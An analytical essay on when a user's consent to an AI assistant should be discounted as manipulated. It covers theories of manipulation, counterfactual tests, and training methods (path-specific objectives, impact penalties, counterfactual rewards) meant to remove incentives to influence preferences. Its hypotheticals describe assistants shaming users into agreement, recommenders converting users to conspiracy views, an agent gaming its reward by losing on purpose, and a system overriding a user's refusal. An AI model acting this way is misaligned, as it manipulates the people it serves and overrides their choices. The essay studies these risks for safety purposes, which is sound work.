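The main rival to the bypassing account is the view that manipulation is a kind of trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet, and that manipulators try to make them fall short. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

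This account fits the woman's case well because it explains how true statements can be used to manipulate someone. Each reminder of a past regret may have been accurate, but together they could make her dwell on a few bad decisions and forget many good ones. The account also gives someone judging her agreement specific questions, such as whether she was more frightened than the accident figures justified.

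Philosophers disagree about whether, for influence to count as manipulation, the mental state it produces must actually be faulty or only seem faulty to the manipulator. For consent, the state's actual effect on the person's decision matters more. A developer that sincerely thought a person's terror was appropriate could still have produced an agreement she would not have given if she were calm.

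But charm, peer pressure and nagging don't always make a person's mental state faulty. In his more recent Mistake Account, Noggle tries to include pressure by saying that it works through akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, as the parent does who buys the phone while thinking it a bad idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether this is convincing. Akrasia wouldn't explain the case of the woman, who sincerely thinks she was right to agree.

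Klenk raises a different problem. Trickery requires an intention to trick, and an AI system might not have intentions. Some software tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts whichever sells most, which can give a company a manipulative page that nobody planned. Klenk suggests that influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person.

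Training on approval can easily produce a system that is indifferent to the woman's reasons, so Klenk's criterion is a good reason to be suspicious of her assistant. The criterion is less useful for judging a particular agreement, since such a system may still tell her something true and important because doing so happens to get her to agree.

### A definition for AI systems that use language

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, combine several of these accounts. A language agent, in their sense, is an AI system that acts only by producing text. They call its communication manipulative if:

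1. the person registers something from the agent; and
2. the person responds in a way that
   - (a) benefits the agent; and
   - (b) results from a bypassing of the person's rational deliberation, a faulty mental state that the person has adopted, or pressure, meaning that the agent will impose a cost if the person doesn't do what it says.

The first clause requires only that something the agent communicates reaches the person. Clause (a) excludes accidents by requiring that the person's response help the system achieve its objective, as the woman's agreement does. Developers can often check this because they know what objective they trained the system to pursue. But the clause is too narrow for judging consent, because the woman's agreement would have the same defect if the assistant had shamed her through an error that didn't help it achieve its objective.

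Clause (b) requires only one of the three causes, so the definition covers nagging as well as trickery. The clause also requires the response to result from that cause, so a failed guilt trip doesn't count. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition of manipulation may be too broad, since it includes graphic warnings about smoking, stories that play on the emotions and jokes that work by briefly misleading the listener. They accept this because, for safety, they would rather know about all such behaviour, and they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. Klenk objects that a definition met by satisfying any one of several criteria has the false positives of all of them. Different kinds of manipulation also need different remedies. Labelling a message as persuasive might help against hidden influence but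 do nothing about nagging.

A broad test for whether influence bypassed a person's reasoning is reasonable when a developer is deciding which conversations to examine. That breadth would be a serious fault in a rule for discounting consent, because a woman who gave up smoking after seeing a frightening picture should not lose her say over her own treatment.

Later researchers have kept the central idea. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) say in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that manipulation bypasses a person's rational capabilities "at least in paradigmatic cases". One of their examples is a fitness assistant that hides the risks of too much exercise so that someone will keep using the assistant. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the large Google DeepMind experiment, defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason.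 It distinguishes the harm of the process, which occurs even if the attempt fails, from any harm that results.

To measure the process, the researchers had another AI model search the chatbots' replies for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- maligning other groups;
- making people doubt their surroundings;
- making people doubt their own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
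- false urgency or scarcity.

Praise is not on the list, so the assistant's compliments when the woman stayed at home would not count. Some of the reminders might count as appeals to guilt.

Some of these cues may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are only correlations, and a chatbot might appeal to fear mainly with people who are already resisting it.

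### Combining the two tests

Each test makes up for a weakness in the other. The counterfactual test can detect that an influence changed the answer but can't tell a diagnosis from a guilt trip. The bypassing test can tell them apart but doesn't reveal whether the guilt trip made any difference. Together they give four cases:

| | The influence bypassed her reasoning | The influence did not bypass her reasoning |
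|---|---|---|
| She would have refused without it | Shame over past decisions changes her mind. Discount the agreement. | A true diagnosis changes her mind. The agreement counts. |
| She would have agreed anyway | The assistant tries to shame her, but she had already decided. The agreement counts. | The accident figures confirm what she had already decided. The agreement counts. |

An agreement that counts here must still meet the ordinary conditions for consent. In the bottom left case, the assistant may also have wronged her by trying to shame her, even though the attempt did not affect her answer.

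Real conversations often mix the two kinds of influence. Suppose the assistant tells the woman about the irregular heart readings and also flatters her for being so careful. She would have refused without the conversation, and part of it may have bypassed her reasoning. If we ran the two tests separately, her agreement would fail both, even if the diagnosis alone would have persuaded her. The combined rule avoids this:

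> Discount an agreement only if it depends on the bypassing part of the influence.

To apply the test, one removes only the influence that bypassed her reasoning and keeps everything else in the baseline, including the facts, fair arguments and honest offers. The baseline still leaves out pressure that the insurer's chatbot never applied. Unlike the counterfactual test, this gives a principled way to decide what the baseline should contain. The decision still isn't easy, because someone has to judge which parts of the influence bypassed her reasoning.

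Gabriel and colleagues quote the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the EU AI Act, which combined the same two questions. The draft would have banned certain manipulative techniques if they appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and thereby caused a decision the person would not otherwise have made. The technique also had to cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. The harm requirement makes sense for a ban but not for consent, because cancelling the woman's trips without permission would wrong her even if it did her no harm.

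Consent can still count when an influence that bypassed someone's reasoning also helped her to reason. Suppose the woman is too frightened to open her cardiologist's letter, and the assistant makes her feel so guilty about her mother's worrying that she opens it. She reads it, thinks for a week and agrees. Without the guilt she would have refused, because she would never have read the letter. But the baseline should include the letter's contents, because she was entitled to consider them. If she would also have agreed after opening the letter for any other reason, her agreement counts.

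### How many agreements to discount

In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 people agreed after a month with the assistant, compared with 400 of 1,000 without it. Suppose another 1,000 people receive only the facts, and 600 of them agree. If the full conversations added nothing to those facts except influence that bypassed people's reasoning, that influence must have caused the extra 100 agreements.

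For these figures, the bounds on the probability of necessity put the share of agreements to discount between 1/7 (14%) and 4/7 (57%). So between 100 and 400 of the 700 people who agreed would have refused if they had received only the facts. When the comparison was with no assistant, the range was 300 to 600. The combined rule lowers both ends by 200 because it no longer penalises the assistant for informing people.

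The low figure is correct only if the influence that bypassed people's reasoning discouraged none of them from consenting. DeepMind's results on fear and guilt are a reason to doubt that.

The woman's own agreement is harder to defend than these totals suggest, because she refused on the first day. Suppose the people in the group that received only the facts had also answered once at the start, and half had refused:

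| First answer | Agree after the full conversation | Agree on the facts alone | Share to discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 450 of 500 | 440 of 500 | 2–13% |
| Refused | 250 of 500 | 160 of 500 | 36–100% |
| Everyone | 700 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 14–44% |

With these invented figures, nearly everyone who was willing at first would have agreed on the facts alone. For someone who refused at first and later agreed, the chance of this is at most 64%. The woman's agreement therefore fails if the test requires a chance of two in three, and we can't tell whether it would pass if the test required 50%.

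The calculation also treats everything except the facts as influence that bypassed her reasoning, which may overstate that influence. The assistant might have argued that she could keep climbing in summer, or that her savings could not cover both the restaurant and a long recovery. A further group could receive these arguments as well as the facts. If 650 of 1,000 people in that group agreed, the share to discount would fall to between 7% and 50%.

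### Separating facts from framing

All these figures depend on being able to present the facts without the influence. Gorin describes a case where this is difficult. Ms Jackson, who is ninety and very ill, demands an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks would be futile. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her that 10% do not, which is equally true. She decides the treatment is too risky and refuses it, as he hoped. If he had given her the survival rate, she would have kept demanding it.

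There is no false or irrelevant sentence here to remove, and no neutral way to state the figure, since even a doctor who gives both versions has to give one first. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing a frame deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into one another, but a man still may not deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. Similarly, the assistant has to phrase the accident figures somehow, but that doesn't entitle it to choose whatever wording will make the woman agree.

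Researchers can at least measure how much the wording matters. Suppose 620 of 1,000 people agree when they read how many winter climbers die, and 580 of 1,000 agree when they read how many come home. The share to discount is then 11–54% with the first wording and 17–60% with the second. The difference is small compared with the width of either range. But if the wording changed most people's answers, "the facts alone" would no longer describe a single baseline.

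Framing also includes how information is selected and presented. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) lists several influences of this kind that bypass reason, including withholding relevant facts, burying them under irrelevant ones and repeating a claim until it seems more likely to be true. The assistant could do all of this without saying anything false or emotional. It might inform the woman by mentioning a climbing accident once, but if it brought up the same accident on twenty evenings, she could come to think such accidents are far more common than they are.

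Sorting a transcript sentence by sentence would therefore miss much of the influence and could also flag innocent remarks. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation. Whoever judges the woman's agreement needs to see the whole month, including what the assistant left out and when it raised each subject.

Even if someone could mark every remark that bypassed the person's reasoning, deleting those remarks would not show what she would have said without them, because her replies to them shaped the rest of the conversation. It would be better to give similar people an assistant that presents the same facts without praise or repeated reminders. Someone would have to check what this assistant said, since DeepMind's chatbots sometimes used manipulative cues even when not instructed to.

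Researchers studying groups of people can often separate facts from framing well enough to compare two ways of asking for permission. But in one person's conversation, a single remark can both convey a fact and frame it. When the woman's assistant reminds her of a trip that went badly, the reminder gives her relevant evidence about her judgement and may also shame her. If nobody can tell which of these moved her, the doubt should count against the developer, which could have designed the assistant to give her the evidence without the nightly repetition.

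### Asking whether she would reject how it happened

The philosopher John Christman proposes an alternative test: whether the person would reject the preference if she saw how it had formed. This avoids having to sort rational influences from non-rational ones. Someone could show the woman the month's transcripts, point out how often the assistant had raised her regrets, and ask what she thinks of her new caution. If she would be appalled, her agreement looks doubtful. If she had wanted help becoming more careful, she might approve of the reminders, and her agreement would then pass the test.

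Mandava and Millum use an idea similar to Christman's to describe one kind of manipulation. A member of the Hare Krishna movement gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. The passer-by has no interest in supporting the movement but donates because she feels bad about walking away with a gift. On reflection, she would reject that feeling as a reason to donate. Mandava and Millum ask about her reason for a particular act, whereas Christman asks how a preference developed.

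Under Christman's test, the woman would judge the month using values that the month may have changed. Rawls's converts might approve of their conversion for the same reason. Christman therefore requires that nothing distort the person's reflection, but to check this we again have to decide which influences distort reasoning. The woman's rejection of what the assistant had done would be stronger evidence than her approval, because the assistant's influence would probably have made her more inclined to approve.

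## Training a system not to profit from consent it causes

All of these tests apply after the system has obtained an agreement, and they require evidence that is often missing. A developer could instead train the assistant beforehand so that it gains nothing by changing the woman's answer. People trust an adviser more when her fee doesn't depend on what they decide. An agreement would likewise be less suspect if the system had no reason to seek it.

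### The path from conversation to reward

In ordinary training, the assistant's conversation can affect its reward like this:

> what the assistant says → what the woman prefers → whether she agrees → reward

Each arrow means that one thing can affect the next. Since the path runs through her preferences, the assistant can have an instrumental control incentive to change them.

*Agent Incentives* combines two conditions in this idea: the system would gain if the variable were different, and its decision can make it different. The woman's preferences before she installed the assistant can meet only the first condition, because nothing the assistant says will change the past. Her preferences at the end of the month can meet both. Formally, suppose a decision d could affect a variable X without affecting anything else. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, this would change the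 expected reward:

> E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c]

Here U is the total reward, X_d is the value X would take after decision d, c is what the system knows when it decides, and E is an average over chance.

A system can cause a side effect without having an incentive to cause it. If the assistant's gloomy weather reports make the woman more cautious, but her caution earns the assistant no reward, it has no incentive to make her cautious.

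The developer could break the path by never rewarding anything that depends on her agreement. But then the assistant would get no reward for blocking trips, even for people who had always wanted them blocked. A path-specific objective is more selective because it excludes only those effects of an action that run through a chosen variable.

### Scoring actions with predicted preferences

To use Farquhar and colleagues' method, a developer first decides which parts of the world are delicate state, meaning parts that are hard to set a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A reward may be hard to set because nobody can defend a ranking of the possible outcomes, as with political views. A reward may also be illegal, as when a trading system would profit by pushing a market price. The woman's attitude to risk is delicate because nobody can write down how much she ought to fear avalanches.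 Her bookings and bank balance are easier to set rewards for, so the developer can treat them as ordinary state.

The developer then chooses a default action and predicts what the delicate state would be if the system took it. To score any other action, the developer works out the reward it would earn if the ordinary state responded to that action but the delicate state took its predicted values. Training then favours the actions with the highest scores:

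> score of action a = U(a, π, Z_ā, ε)

In this formula, ā is the default action, Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have been after ā, and π is the policy the system expects to follow later. ε stands for chance events, which stay the same whichever action the developer scores.

Suppose the assistant gets 10 points if the woman grants the permission, and that she has a 40% chance of granting it if the assistant leaves her alone and a 90% chance if it praises her caution. Ordinary training gives the assistant an average of 4 points for leaving her alone and 9 for praising her. A path-specific objective that treats leaving her alone as the default gives an average of 4 points for either, so the assistant gains nothing by praising her.

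Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default:

| Method | Predicted preferences | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What they would become under a trusted policy | The developer can simulate the person and the policy well |
| State baseline | What they would become under a rule for how such preferences usually change | The developer knows how they usually change |
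| Fixed state | The same as at a recorded starting point | They are unlikely to change much |

The prediction of the woman's preferences must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored. If a developer updated the prediction with answers she gave after two weeks of praise, some of the incentive would return. If a developer predicted her preferences under the assistant's own policy, the training would again be ordinary reinforcement learning.

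The method also removes some good incentives. If the default assistant would not have mentioned the woman's irregular heart readings, the trained assistant earns no extra credit when telling her about them leads her to agree. The developer could treat her fear and shame, but not her knowledge, as delicate, which would resemble the bypassing test. But the assistant would still gain by choosing whichever true facts made her agree. It seems better to reward it separately for telling her important facts, whatever she decides.

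### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that must reach an ice cream before it melts. A person standing beside a river blocks the short route, and the robot can knock them into the water. In this example, the delicate state is the person's position.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
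| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary robot barges, takes the short way and earns a total of 10. With a path-specific objective and a fixed state, the developer computes the rewards as if the person were still on the path. Barging then doesn't open the short way, so the robot takes the long way and earns 1.

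A penalty of 11 for barging would also work, since it would make the ordinary robot's route worth −1. Path-specific objectives are meant for cases where nobody knows what to penalise.

The robot can still benefit from an accident. In another version, it acts at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. The person is then no longer blocking the short way, so the robot takes it on purpose. This raises its average reward to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for barging. Farquhar and colleagues think adapting to changed circumstances like this is often desirable.

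This limitation is serious for consent, because training removes the assistant's reason to cause an agreement but still lets it profit from one it causes by accident. Suppose a clumsy remark by the assistant frightens the woman into agreeing. An assistant trained like the robot would accept her agreement without discounting it and start blocking her trips. Someone would still have to apply the discounting rule before the assistant acted.

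### Preferences that drift anyway

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in their recommender simulation, where users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender earned a point for each click, and users who clicked came back more often. At regular intervals, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. Under ordinary training, this gradually favoured recommenders that attracted predictable users and made those users' tastes even more predictable.

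The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because a platform may fairly earn loyalty with good recommendations. All three ways of setting the default slowed preference drift by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better. They did not meaningfully affect accuracy or how loyalty changed, and they added less than 15% to the training time.

But preferences kept drifting, as they did even when recommendations were random. More accurate recommenders showed people their favourite topics more often, which strengthened their interest in them. An older method, which moved recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first. It eventually produced more drift because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

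A path-specific objective is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people hear arguments from many directions. The eight-week experiment in which a chatbot's covert arguments barely moved people's views gives this some support.

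The woman's attitude to climbing may be less stable. Suppose the developer also rewards the assistant for pleasant conversations, and she enjoys being praised for staying at home. The assistant has no incentive to change her mind about the permission, but its praise still makes her more cautious. Her agreement could then depend on its influence just as much as before.

For this reason, Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of an incentive to influence, which covers any objective whose best policies all change how people develop, even if only as a side effect. Their definition is more useful for predicting what will happen to the woman, while the narrower one shows what the developer needs to change in training to remove the assistant's motive. One example can prove that a state is unstable, but proving stability is much harder, and stability is usually a matter of degree.

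### Effects that experiments can't isolate

The scores can also be hard to work out. Suppose that on the first evening the assistant suggests the woman rest her sore knee, and she skips a climb. Skipping it saves her money, which the developer wants to include in the score, but also makes her less keen on climbing, which the developer wants to leave out. To score the suggestion, the developer needs to know what would happen if she saved the money by staying at home but had the preferences of someone who went climbing.

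No experiment can create that situation. Researchers could make the suggestion to half of a large group and compare the results, but everyone who skipped the climb would experience both effects. Farquhar and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever an action changes something that then affects the reward in two ways, only one of which the objective counts. Experiments can identify effects over a single step, but the woman's case lasts a month.

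Developers can calculate the scores in a simulation, where they can give a person one history for her bank balance and another for her preferences. With additional assumptions, they may also be able to estimate or bound the effects for real people. If the prediction is wrong but still independent of the assistant's actions, the incentive doesn't return, though the assistant may learn to serve someone quite unlike the woman. Developers also need a reasonable diagram of what causes what, and some way to observe beliefs and preferences that people may not express.

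### Penalising influence

A developer could instead let the assistant's influence count but subtract points for it. Such impact penalties depend on how far a person has moved from a baseline. Carroll and colleagues proposed one for recommender systems in 2022. They compare how much a user values the recommended items with how much he would have valued the same items if his preferences had developed in some way the designers trust:

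> D = Σ E[value to the user as he is − value to him under the trusted preferences]

The sum runs over time. If a recommender makes someone fond of conspiracy videos and then shows him more of them, the first value is high and the second is low, so D is large.

The researchers trained a model on simulated users' past choices. It predicted how the users' preferences would change almost as well as a model that knew the true rules. By the researchers' measure of safety, a recommender trained for long-term engagement was 35% worse than one that looked only a step ahead, which was itself 40% worse than one with the penalty. The penalised recommender still generated engagement, but it had an advantage on the safety measure because it was trained to avoid the same shifts that the measure penalised.

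Under a penalty, however, the woman's preferences still affect the assistant's reward. Ward and colleagues point out that this gives the assistant a reason to keep her close to the baseline, so it may discourage new interests that would take her away from it.

In the earlier example, suppose the assistant loses 1.2 points for every 10 percentage points by which her chance of agreeing differs from the baseline of 40%. The assistant now earns 9 − 6 = 3 points by praising her, less than the 4 it gets by leaving her alone, so the penalty works so far. But suppose a friend's accident, which nobody predicted when setting the baseline, raises her chance of agreeing to 60%. The assistant then gets 6 − 2.4 = 3.6 points if it does nothing, but 4 if it talks her back down to 40%.

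An assistant with a path-specific objective that starts from her current preferences gains nothing by reversing the change. If a penalised assistant reversed it, the discounting rule wouldn't apply, because the rule covers only agreements and this assistant would be trying to preserve her refusal.

Penalties have the advantage of also discouraging side effects. Path-specific objectives don't prevent echo chambers, in which a recommender narrows people's interests by repeatedly showing them what they already like. Ward and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, but warn that this would bring back some of the incentive to keep people from changing.

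### Learning what people would have said

Path-specific objectives generalise earlier work on systems that learn their goals from people while already pursuing those goals. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Becoming a banker earns 10 points and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

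Learning is called "uninfluenceable" if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not control. For example, suppose someone tells a system to pursue the goal written on a note in an envelope. If the note will be written an hour from now, the system can write it itself and so choose its own goal. If the goal is instead whatever the note would have said had nobody switched the system on, writing a new note doesn't change the goal.

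Leaving the average outcome unchanged isn't enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and the program normally gets a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is still one half, but the program can now get its point much more easily, by losing on purpose.

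Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example in a small grid world, where a learner lost 0.1 points per move. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking either and went straight for the banker's money. It expected 4.9 points under its own uncertain goal but got −0.1 under the parents' goal. A learner that used what the mother would have said went for the stethoscope and got 0.9.

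The woman's assistant could have similar reasons to avoid asking her a question if it expected her to say no, or to save the question for an evening when she was tired. Requiring an actual yes deals with the avoidance but not the timing.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) turns the same idea into a counterfactual reward function, under which the system pursues the goal that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The system then has no reason to alter their instructions except to learn more about what they would have said. Even this exception can be dangerous, because the system might interrogate someone aggressively to find out.

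Such a system may also ignore a real instruction that people would not have given under the safe policy. Suppose the woman withdraws her permission because the assistant has become annoying. If a quieter assistant would never have annoyed her, a system that followed its counterfactual goal might keep blocking her trips. The discounting rule forbids this, because consent she would have given without the assistant's influence can't replace her actual refusal. The developer would therefore have to make every refusal binding, separately from the training reward. The paper proposes a similar measure that lets users switch the system from the predicted goal to the one they have currently given it.

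### Whose ratings should count?

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares several objectives using the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Before Bob becomes a believer, he rates exposure to the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Afterwards, he rates exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. One exposure makes him a believer, and leaving him alone once changes him back.

The next table gives totals over five steps, starting before he is a believer.

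| Objective | Whose ratings count | Expose him every time | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each step | 300 | 50 |
| Final | Bob's at the end | 500 | 50 |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | −500 | 50 |
| Natural shifts | Bob's as he would have been without the system | −500 | 50 |
| Constrained | Bob's at each step, but the system may not change how he develops | Not allowed | 50 |

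The real-time objective, as described earlier, makes converting Bob worthwhile over three or more steps. The final objective is worse because Bob, by then a believer, rates even his first exposure favorably, which makes converting him worthwhile in a single step. Carroll and colleagues liken standard training on human preferences to the final objective, because people judge a chatbot's reply only after reading it.

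The initial objective protects Bob here, but if he started as a believer, it would reward the system for keeping him one. Exposing him five times would then score 500, while leaving him alone would score −500. Even if he changed his mind by chance, the system would gain by converting him again. Users of the therapy chatbot faced the same risk of lock-in.

The natural-shifts objective avoids this, because a believer left alone would soon stop believing. With these figures, the system would expose him once more and then leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues treat Farquhar and colleagues' formula as an objective of this kind.

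The natural-shifts objective can still produce harmful influence, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but he doesn't pursue it. His assistant could persuade him to, but he would then hate the life. Without the assistant he would keep his ambition, so the objective counts only the ratings of the ambitious Derek. The assistant therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

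The objective fails with clickbait for a similar reason. A user who hasn't seen much clickbait rates it highly, but loses trust in the recommendations after seeing more of it. Since the objective uses the ratings he would give while he still trusts them, the system keeps serving clickbait. A long-term real-time objective would mostly avoid clickbait, because the user's later disappointment would lower the score. Ignoring the system's effect on a user's preferences removes the incentive to manipulate him, but it can also remove an incentive to avoid harming him.

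The constrained objective prevents all these changes by forbidding any departure from how the person would otherwise have developed. But this rules out almost all action, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the best permitted policy is to do nothing. Even teaching the woman something useful about avalanches could break the constraint.

Training a system to consider only the next rating doesn't solve the problem either. With the real-time objective, it would leave Bob alone, because one exposure scores −100, but it would choose clickbait, which the user enjoys at first. A system that makes only one choice at a time can also learn long-term strategies, for example if a video platform chooses each video to maximise a user's total viewing in a session and repeatedly retrains the system on the results.

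No formula can get every case right from the ratings alone, because Bob's ratings are identical to those of the tired user with the personal trainer. The training method can't determine whether the woman's case is more like Bob's or the tired user's, so the developer has to decide.

### Language models

Developers still train language models on approval from users the models may have influenced. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes using the "Love" reactions people gave to replies from Meta's chatbot. The researchers trained a separate model to predict whether a reply would get a "Love" reaction, based on the reply, the latest message and up to ten earlier turns. They combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety.

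Predicting approval removes the incentive to influence it only if the prediction is about the user before the chatbot influenced them. The model of "Love" reactions uses earlier turns, so it can predict the approval of someone the chatbot has already won over. The safety score may discourage harmful replies, but the reward still depends on preferences that the chatbot can influence.

Searches of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no tests of language models trained with a path-specific objective. The experimental support therefore comes from small simulations in which researchers chose how people's preferences would change.

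*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) offers some guidance for designing such a test, although it measured existing models rather than training new ones. Models behaved differently as the incentive changed in a bargaining task and a committee task, where the incentive was part of how the task worked. The incentive had little effect in an inbox-sorting task, as the researchers had predicted, and they conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt isn't enough. A test of path-specific training should therefore use tasks where manipulation actually benefits the model. Telling a model that it has nothing to gain from the woman's agreement would not be enough.

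Language also makes the method harder to apply. In the ice cream example, the robot's route is separate from the person's position, but a sentence the assistant writes to the woman can both give her something to judge and change how she judges it. Researchers could start with simulated users, having one copy of a user read the assistant's actual messages and another read those of a trusted default. They would then use the second copy's preferences to score the first conversation. They would still have to separate what the first copy learned about the permission from how the messages changed its preferences.

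## When no uninfluenced version of the person exists

Every version of the discounting rule compares the woman who agreed with someone like her who never went through the month of praise and reminders. But everything shapes people's preferences, so one might object that no uninfluenced woman exists whose answer could settle the matter. This objection has several parts, which may need separate replies.

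### Preferences that form in the asking

The counterfactual test assumes that the woman has an answer, or at least a steady chance of giving one, before anyone asks her. Kanwal and Tran survey decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference on the spot, using the wording, the alternatives and whatever the setting brings to mind. A treatment appeals to more people when its description mentions survival instead of death. Preferences also vary with whether researchers ask people to choose, rate or price the options. Many people, for example, choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the unlikely one. The order of survey questions also affects the answers. Some theorists model this with mathematics from quantum physics, treating a person as having no definite preference until the question produces one.

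Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". This is a problem for the rule because the baseline includes the assistant's request, which has to be worded in some way. "Shall I stop you taking trips that are too dangerous?" and "May I overrule you about your own weekends?" could describe the same permission. If most people like the woman would say yes to one and no to the other, there is no single fact about what she would have said when asked.

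Her refusal on the first day has the same weakness. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. Saying no may have made her more certain that she wanted to refuse.

Watching her more closely would not reveal what she truly wants. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a proof that nobody can work out both what a person wants and how rational she is from her behaviour alone. We first have to assume something about what counts as a mistake. If the woman agrees on some evenings and refuses on others, she may want the block and resist out of pride, or she may not want it and give in when tired.

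Still, these findings don't mean that phrasing can get people to say anything. In the experiment by Keswani and colleagues, participants gave their usual answer about who should receive a kidney at least 80% of the time, even though few people have ever had to make that decision. Kanwal and Tran distinguish passing wants from goals, identities and values, and describe values as fairly persistent. The woman may have no fixed view about a standing permission but still be firmly attached to climbing.

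### A life without the system

The objection is stronger when someone has used a system for years. Suppose the woman is thirty and has had the assistant since she was eighteen. It helped her choose a degree, suggested the city she lives in and found the club where she learned to climb. Without it, she might have a different job and never have climbed. She could have led many different lives, and there may be no fact about which one she would have led.

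Imagining the assistant switched off today would not show us an uninfluenced woman either. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, note that pilots who rely heavily on autopilot can lose flying skills, and imagine experienced radiologists becoming worse at reading scans unaided. Similarly, a woman who has never planned a trip alone might accept the block because she doesn't trust her own judgement. The assistant helped cause that dependence, but this baseline treats it as part of her character.

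Starting the comparison a year ago would give us a recognisable person, and researchers could run the experiment. But it would treat the effects of the assistant's previous eleven years of influence as her own. An earlier starting point includes less of that influence but makes the uninfluenced woman harder to describe.

### When everyone has an assistant

Removing one assistant also removes little of the influence on the woman if everyone around her has one. In the earlier experiment, 700 of 1,000 people agreed when they had the assistant, and 400 agreed without it. If the experiment were repeated after most of the country had adopted similar systems, the second group would still have no assistant, but their climbing partners would repeat what their own assistants had said about avalanches, and their insurers would have come to expect a block. The number who agree in that group might then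 rise to 650.

By Tian and Pearl's formula, the share of the 700 who would have refused without their own assistant falls from 43–86% to 7–50%. Each assistant looks less influential, even though the assistants together influence people more than before. An assistant can pass the counterfactual test because systems like it have already influenced everyone else.

Kanwal and Tran mention an experiment in which automated agents encouraged cooperation only between particular pairs of people, but cooperation increased across the whole network. Trivedi and colleagues argue more generally that people, organisations and other AI systems all adapt when someone deploys a new AI system. They are writing about cooperation, but the same adaptations would also affect what people agree to.

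Researchers could compare whole towns with and without assistants while some towns still have none. Removing every AI system from the baseline would be harder, because employers, hospitals and insurers would also behave differently, and the woman's answer would depend on a society nobody has observed.

### Preferences that injustice shaped

Even if we could describe the woman as she would be without any AI system, her preferences would still reflect the influence of advertising, parents and friends. It isn't obvious why their influence should count for more than the assistant's.

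This is most troubling when the earlier influence was unjust. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a woman who underfeeds herself so that her husband and sons can have more food than they need. She sincerely prefers this, but an oppressive society taught her to. Suppose an AI assistant does her family's shopping, and after months of honest conversation she lets it order a full share for her. The discounting rule compares her choice with the one she would have made if the system had been inactive. She would have refused, so the rule discounts her agreement and in effect favors the preference that oppression gave her.

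Enoch agrees that outside causes can't be the problem in themselves, since nobody's preferences are entirely self-created. He argues that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in an appropriate way. How far it falls short depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

The words "in an appropriate way" exclude coincidences. Suppose a kidnapper happens to lock someone in a room with a piano, and she comes to love playing it. Her love of the piano can still be her own, because the injustice of the kidnapping had nothing to do with the music.

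Under a demanding theory of justice, very few preferences might be fully autonomous. Enoch accepts that many may not be fully autonomous, but he sees this as a fault in politics, and perhaps in the human condition, rather than in his theory. He adds that someone can make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding how it arose and then endorsing it.

In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) reads Enoch as saying that such choices lack the usual protection against interference. But Enoch treats having the final say over one's own life as a separate part of autonomy, and suggests that forcing the woman to eat might violate it. An assistant should therefore not ignore a refusal just because injustice helped produce it.

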